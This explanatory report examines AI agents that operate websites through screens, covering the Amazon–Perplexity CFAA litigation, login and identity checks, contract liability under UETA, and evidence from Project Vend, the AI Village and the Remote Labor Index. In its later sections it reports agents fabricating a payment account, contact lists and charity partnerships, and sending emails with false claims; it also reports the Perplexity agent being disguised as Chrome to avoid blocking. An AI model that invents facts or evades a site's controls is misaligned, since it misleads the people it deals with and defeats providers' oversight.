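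Even where open banking works, customers need an online login to use it. Shah (2026) complains in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking* that this excludes people who don't bank online.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important legal test so far concerns shopping with Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional AI feature called the Assistant. According to the court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser exchanges messages with Amazon.

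Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity broke a 2024 agreement to pause agentic shopping and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports.

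Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Amazon also complained that Comet broke its terms of service and made shopping on its site worse, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Its main legal claim was that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal federal law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

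Perplexity replied that internet users have a right to choose their own AI, and that Amazon's real aim was to protect its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes its statement that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for the adverts. Amazon does have that commercial interest, but this doesn't make the security concern false. An agent inside a customer's account can do real damage if a malicious page misleads it.

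In March 2026, a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order later that month, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports, and overturned it on 4 August.

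The appeal depended on the meaning of "accesses" in the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person. The Assistant is a tool, so the court had to decide which person was using it to access Amazon. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers directly, but Perplexity's servers never did. The court concluded that it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

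In 2016, the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. That ruling seemed to favour Amazon, but it was mainly about authorisation, and the court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. The judges found a 2022 case about BrandTotal more helpful. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but neither product's maker used its own servers to communicate with the website.

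The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser. They said the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

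Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

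This victory is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and noted that Amazon can still enforce its restrictions through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won a ruling that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. But LinkedIn then won on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

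### When the browser runs on the developer's computer

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends on where the browser runs. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer that OpenAI manages, so that computer, not the user's, contacts the website. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat an agent that contacts a site directly as "accessing" it. But the user still chooses the task and signs in, so a court could also decide that the user is responsible, and the August ruling doesn't settle the question.

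OpenAI at first avoided much of this problem by not supporting logins. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the browser works only on public pages and does not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments. OpenAI began allowing logins on 25 August. ChatGPT pauses while the user types a username and password into a separate form, which sends them to the cloud browser without showing them to the model. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

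OpenAI says it doesn't store the password either, but Notebookcheck points out that the signed-in session remains on OpenAI's computer after the task ends. A session is the website's record that someone has logged in, so while it lasts, nobody has to enter the password again.

OpenAI, as the developer, therefore keeps only part of the login: the session but not the password. This protects the user from a model that might reveal the password or type it into the wrong page. The arrangement is between the user and OpenAI, so it does not secure the shop's consent.

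Developers can also run the browser themselves. According to OpenAI's documentation, the developer's application is then responsible for the session and its permissions. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots and to ask the user before a purchase. Again, the website's provider has no part in these decisions.

### Checks that apply to both routes

An agent can't use an API key or a website login until somebody has obtained one, and providers often put checks in the way. These fall into three groups:

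| Check | What it requires | Who must pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Contact details, acceptance of the terms and often a means of payment | The customer, or someone with authority to act for it |
| Identity check | Evidence that the customer is a particular person or a real company | The person named on the account, or the company's representative |
| Test of human presence | Evidence that a person is taking part at that moment | The person using the browser or phone |

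Identity checks are strictest in finance. Before a US bank opens an account for a person, it must collect their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and then verify their identity. An AI agent isn't a person or a company, so it can't hold an account in its own name, however well it fills in forms, and any account it uses has to belong to somebody else.

Some AI services have similar requirements. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), before a US business can create an agent to answer customers' questions in ChatGPT, a representative must verify their identity through Persona, an identity-checking company.

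A CAPTCHA tests whether a user is human but doesn't establish who they are. OpenAI's July guide says that a cloud browser task may stop when it reaches a CAPTCHA, and that ChatGPT can then return the page to the user. A fingerprint or face scan links the approval to the owner of a particular phone. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, requires one of these scans before each purchase.

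Skill with graphical interfaces does little to help an agent pass these checks, because they require an identity or a person's involvement. A developer may face the same checks when signing up for an API key.

But most of the checks happen only once. The shop verifies the office manager in January and still assumes the manager is using the account in June, when it may be an agent. The same can happen with an API key if a developer gives it to another program, but the provider issued that key for software and limited it accordingly.

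### Who has to pay for the order

If an agent orders two hundred boxes of paper instead of two, American law generally holds the person or company using it responsible. The main state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. This covers both programs that send API requests and programs that click buttons, because the definition doesn't specify an interface.

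Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew what the agents were doing at the time. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The word "agent" is misleading here. An employee who buys paper for a company is its agent in the ordinary legal sense and has duties of their own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic agent as a tool, so the software has no duties and the company that used it is bound by what it does.

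To collect payment for the two hundred boxes, the shop would have to show that the order was the company's act. UETA lets it prove this in any way, including with evidence that a security procedure worked. A valid API key would help the shop in much the same way as a successful login.

The company might argue that the agent ignored a clear instruction to buy two boxes. UETA's rule on mistakes would probably not help much. The rule lets an individual avoid the effect of their own error when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Most online checkouts show the quantity before the final click. A court might be more sympathetic if the shop knew the order was a mistake, or had planted text on the page to cause it.

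These laws determine who is bound by the order, not whether the software was allowed on the website. A shop could accept the company's money and still close the company's account for breaking a rule against automated purchases. The Amazon ruling also matters for users, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also the most obvious person to have broken its terms.

### What a general agent adds

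Software acted without providers' consent long before it could interpret an unfamiliar screen. Budgeting services logged in to banks, RPA scripts used employees' passwords on suppliers' websites, and ticket bots bought seats faster than fans could. The bots were common enough for Congress to pass a law in 2016 against circumventing ticket sellers' purchase limits. So, strictly speaking, AI agents were not the first software to take away providers' power to decide whether software may act.

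The practical difference is how much work each new site takes. An office wouldn't spend days writing a script for a supplier it uses twice a year, but a general agent can attempt the supplier's site without one.

Small providers used to be protected by their obscurity. A local printer that didn't want orders from software didn't have to do anything, because no programmer would bother to write software for its site. Now that agents can use graphical interfaces, the printer has to state a rule and find a way to enforce it. Many small firms won't mind, since an order from an agent pays as well as any other. But a clinic may strongly object if it wants patients to read a warning before they book, and so may a shop that limits scarce goods to a few per customer.

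Providers can still try to keep agents out. After the Amazon ruling, Ropes & Gray advised companies to address AI agents in their terms of service, detect bots and limit how quickly visitors can make requests. Large companies can afford these measures, but even they have more trouble identifying an agent in the customer's own browser than an old scraping service that sent thousands of requests from the same few computers. If they block someone by mistake, they also turn away a paying customer.

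Providers may find it easier to restrict the companies that make agents than to restrict individual users. If millions of people each wrote their own script, Amazon could hardly sue them all, but the March injunction would have stopped the Assistant for every Comet user at once. AI companies can also choose to respect a provider's wishes. For example, OpenAI's cloud browser is unavailable on some websites. Some of the provider's power over access therefore passes to a few AI companies as well as to users.

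Providers can also offer agents a better route through WebMCP. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that each website decides which tools to provide. This gives the site some influence over how the agent works, but leaving out a tool for cancelling orders doesn't prevent the agent from clicking the "Cancel" button.

Banks' experience suggests that such compromises can take a long time. American banks and budgeting services have argued over access for more than twenty years, with a federal regulator involved for the last ten, and there is still no enforceable national rule. General agents extend the dispute to websites that have no regulator to settle it and cannot afford to build an API.

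## Whether work done by agents jumped as screen skill rose

If skill with graphical interfaces sharply increases how much work agents finish, some sign of it should have appeared once agents became good at using screens. Researchers can compare the months before and after that change as a rough natural experiment, because they didn't arrange the change themselves.

One possible date for the threshold is 16 December 2025, when Simular announced that its agent had narrowly beaten the human score on OSWorld. Simular's chief executive called this a historic threshold, according to *The machine that learned to click*. That agent had help from code and repeated attempts, so a safer date is April 2026, when an agent using only the screen clearly overtook people.

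Better screen skill should hardly affect the work agents do through code and APIs, so that work can serve as a comparison. If screen work surged after the spring while code and API work continued as before, that would be strong evidence for a threshold. No public record separates the two kinds of work well enough to check this. But there is good evidence of what limited agents before the spring, and some evidence of where their use has grown since.

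### A shop run through tools

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler, because the email tool couldn't send real emails.

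The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

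Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a customer database, a stock list with the cost of each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to approve purchases. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. The sums were small. In one message, a second agent, which Anthropic had made Claudius's chief executive, celebrated a day's revenue of $408.75 and reported $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 quarterly target.

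The browser may have helped, since Anthropic partly credits Claudius's research tools. But Anthropic gives at least as much credit to a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The models and prompts had also improved, and the staff had grown tired of haggling.

Most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The agent acting as chief executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds. It also approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

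Anthropic reports hardly any trouble with interfaces, but the experiment gave Claudius few chances to run into any. People paid the suppliers and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had purpose-built tools for most of the rest. The shop is therefore good evidence that an agent can have convenient tools and still lack business sense, but we can learn little from it about how Claudius would have coped with a supplier's ordering page.

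Similar mistakes continued into 2026. Willison (2026) quotes an account of another business, where the AI agent in charge often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders it had got wrong. He objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part.

### Agents with whole computers

The AI Village gave its agents much wider access. Each had a Linux computer, an internet connection and a Google account, and they shared a group chat. From April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and finding readers for a newsletter. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity while people advised them in the chat. They later made $200 selling their own merchandise, mostly without that help. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment,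 but designed it without a control group.

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking the wrong buttons. It decided that the system was broken, published a plea for help, and led other agents to doubt their own computers. Its misclicks led to poor judgement, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. Structured interfaces caused trouble too. The organisers removed Grok 4 because it couldn't work out how to call the tools they had provided.

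Errors of judgement did at least as much damage. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed it, so each of them lost more than eight hours. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only dozens arrived because the agents had made up many of the addresses. Most of the emails contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist, and greater skill with the email program wouldn't have corrected these claims.

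| | Project Vend | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| How agents acted | Tools for search, messages, prices and stock; later a browser | Whole computers, using clicks, keystrokes and commands |
| Money | Losses at first, then mostly profitable weeks | About $2,000 for charity and $200 in sales |
| Interface trouble | Little reported | Long runs of misclicks; one model couldn't call the tools |
| Poor judgement | Sales below cost, unwise discounts, an illegal contract | Invented contacts and partnerships, neglected goals |

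Agents made poor judgements in both projects, but serious interface trouble appeared mainly where they had to use screens. This is consistent with poor screen skill being one obstacle among others. However, neither project counted failures by type, and the projects differed in their models, goals and amount of human help.

Newer agents in the AI Village did better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for a digital museum and completed 15 chess matches, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8 of each. Tekofsky attributes this to more reliable and effective actions, which could reflect better clicking, better planning or both. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could use its computer only through a terminal, came out ahead in a chess tournament by running the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing its own moves.

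Tekofsky calls computer use "somewhat" of a bottleneck and expects agents that master it to do a wide range of remote work. But the published results of both projects end in December 2025, before agents clearly overtook people on OSWorld, so those results can't show what changed afterwards.

### Paid projects before and after

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers both periods. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data visualisations. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents receive the client's brief and files, and people compare each agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

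When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent of its projects, or six. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The earlier tests had a spending limit, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Spending limit per project |
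|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 |

A sixfold rise in about eight months looks like the jump that the threshold view predicts, since agents overtook people on OSWorld during that time. The new agents were coding agents with an added screen tool, and they worked on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs.

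But the testers changed several other things at once. They allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied a powerful graphics processor when needed. They also added a critic, a separate agent that inspected the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful. Fable 5's budget was three times that of Opus 4.8, partly because its tokens cost more. The July results include no run without the screen tool, so the tool's contribution is unknown.

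In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a command-line setup and with one for computer use. It completed 1.7 per cent of the projects with the first and 0.8 per cent with the second, earning $1,180 and $858. These percentages represent four and two projects, far too few to establish a difference, but they suggest that access to a screen brought no large benefit at the time.

The whole-job formula can nearly reproduce the newer results. With 45 steps per project and the API coverage that Peng measured, it gives a project completion rate of 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7 per cent on OSWorld, and 16 per cent for Fable 5, which scored 86.0 per cent. This is weak evidence that screen skill explains the results, because the figure of 45 comes from fitting the formula to them. A similar improvement in any other skill that agents use throughout a project, such as noticing their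 own mistakes, would produce the same pattern.

The failures don't let us tell the causes apart either. In about 400 evaluations from 2025, 45.6 per cent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 17.6 per cent had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Mazeika and colleagues say many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and games, where checking means looking at the result and moving around in it. An agent might therefore need the screen to inspect a building it had designed in code.

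In July, GPT-5.5 avoided that work when asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed.

The index also provides little evidence about the long tail of services without APIs, because clients' files are already on the agent's computer and the projects don't involve talking to clients or using supplier websites or company approval systems. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over whole professions.

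### Which route the growth took

Most records of agent use are grouped by product or type of work, not by whether the agent used a screen or an API, which makes it hard to tell whether screen control took off in 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, comes closest to separating the two. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than read or reason, rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. The study attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let agents operate a computer or browser.

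This supports the view that people want agents with wide reach. However, the 65 per cent covers every tool that makes changes, not just those that work through a screen. The growth also began long before agents matched people on OSWorld, and the data stop before the safer date of April 2026. Software-related tools still accounted for 90 per cent of use.

Use of coding agents grew rapidly over the same months. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, report that active users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though this counts tasks assigned, whether or not Codex finished them.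 Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

If this growth came mainly from code, screen skill is less likely to have been the main cause of agents' spread in 2026. It could still have contributed, because coding agents can have screen tools too, as the Remote Labor Index tests show. Neither company reports how much of its growth came from code and how much from screen use.

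Office work has also become a common use. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. Business operations, such as combining status updates or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4 per cent of sessions, and software development 8.7 per cent. Optimists expected screen skill to open up this kind of work, and the timing fits. But the analysis sorts sessions by subject, not by how Cowork did the work, and an agent can reconcile two spreadsheets by editing the files without using a graphical interface.

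Money is even harder to trace, because no AI company appears to publish its revenue from screen control separately from its revenue from code and API tools. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds larger budgets for AI-related projects, but a budget doesn't show which interface an agent will use.

### Firms across the economy

Broader surveys show that AI use is growing. According to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, about 18 per cent of US firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, an average rise of half a percentage point a month. Two readings are too few to show whether the rise sped up in the spring, and the survey question covers any use of AI, including drafting letters with a chatbot.

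In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is some evidence against a large and immediate jump in valuable work, but it is far from decisive, because a company that already reported a small effect would still be counted in the 37 per cent if that effect had doubled.

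### Delays and simultaneous improvements

A real threshold could easily not show up in these surveys yet. A bank that decided in May to let an agent update its customer database would still have to give it a login, test it on old files and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Agents in use also tend to do less than they could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the time Claude Code worked without interruption rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. The increase seems to depend partly on how much people trust an agent, which takes time to change.

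By the spring, agents had become good at two-minute tasks but still failed most of the much longer ones in OSWorld 2.0. If employers need agents that can finish the longer tasks, the improvement that matters to them may not have happened yet.

A clear jump in 2026 would be just as hard to interpret, because models were improving at almost everything. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden leaps in narrow groups of tasks. Better screen skill can't explain gains on text tasks, so part of any rise in the work agents finished would probably have happened without it.

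### Separating screen skill from everything else

A controlled trial could separate the causes. Researchers would give an older and a newer model a large sample of real office jobs, including some with steps that have no API. Each model would attempt the jobs with three sets of tools, keeping the time, budget and instructions the same. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison works.

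| Tools available | Jobs finished by older model | Jobs finished by newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing APIs only | 10% | 15% |
| Existing APIs and the screen | 12% | 45% |
| An API built for every step | 40% | 60% |

The bottom row measures how well each model does when no API is missing. Its rise from 40 to 60 per cent would reflect general improvement. Missing APIs lower the older model's result by 30 percentage points (40 minus 10), and using the screen recovers only 2 of them. They lower the newer model's result by 45 points, and using the screen recovers 30. In this example, screen skill has gone from recovering almost none of the loss to recovering two-thirds of it.

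If the newer model had finished only 20 per cent of jobs using the screen, it would have recovered just 5 of the 45 points lost, and a boom in agents' work would need another explanation. Testing several successive models would show whether the recovered share jumped at one release or rose gradually.

People would have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, and the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25 per cent that human evaluators accepted. The judge had trouble operating the programs needed to inspect the work, so it could miss the same faults that the agent had missed.

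The index's organisers could run part of this trial now by giving Fable 5 the same projects and budget with the screen tool switched off. That would measure the tool's value for design and media work, but not for services that an agent can reach only through a website or a company login. For those, a company could give agents screen access in a random half of its offices, then compare how many jobs are completed in each half and how long staff spend correcting them.
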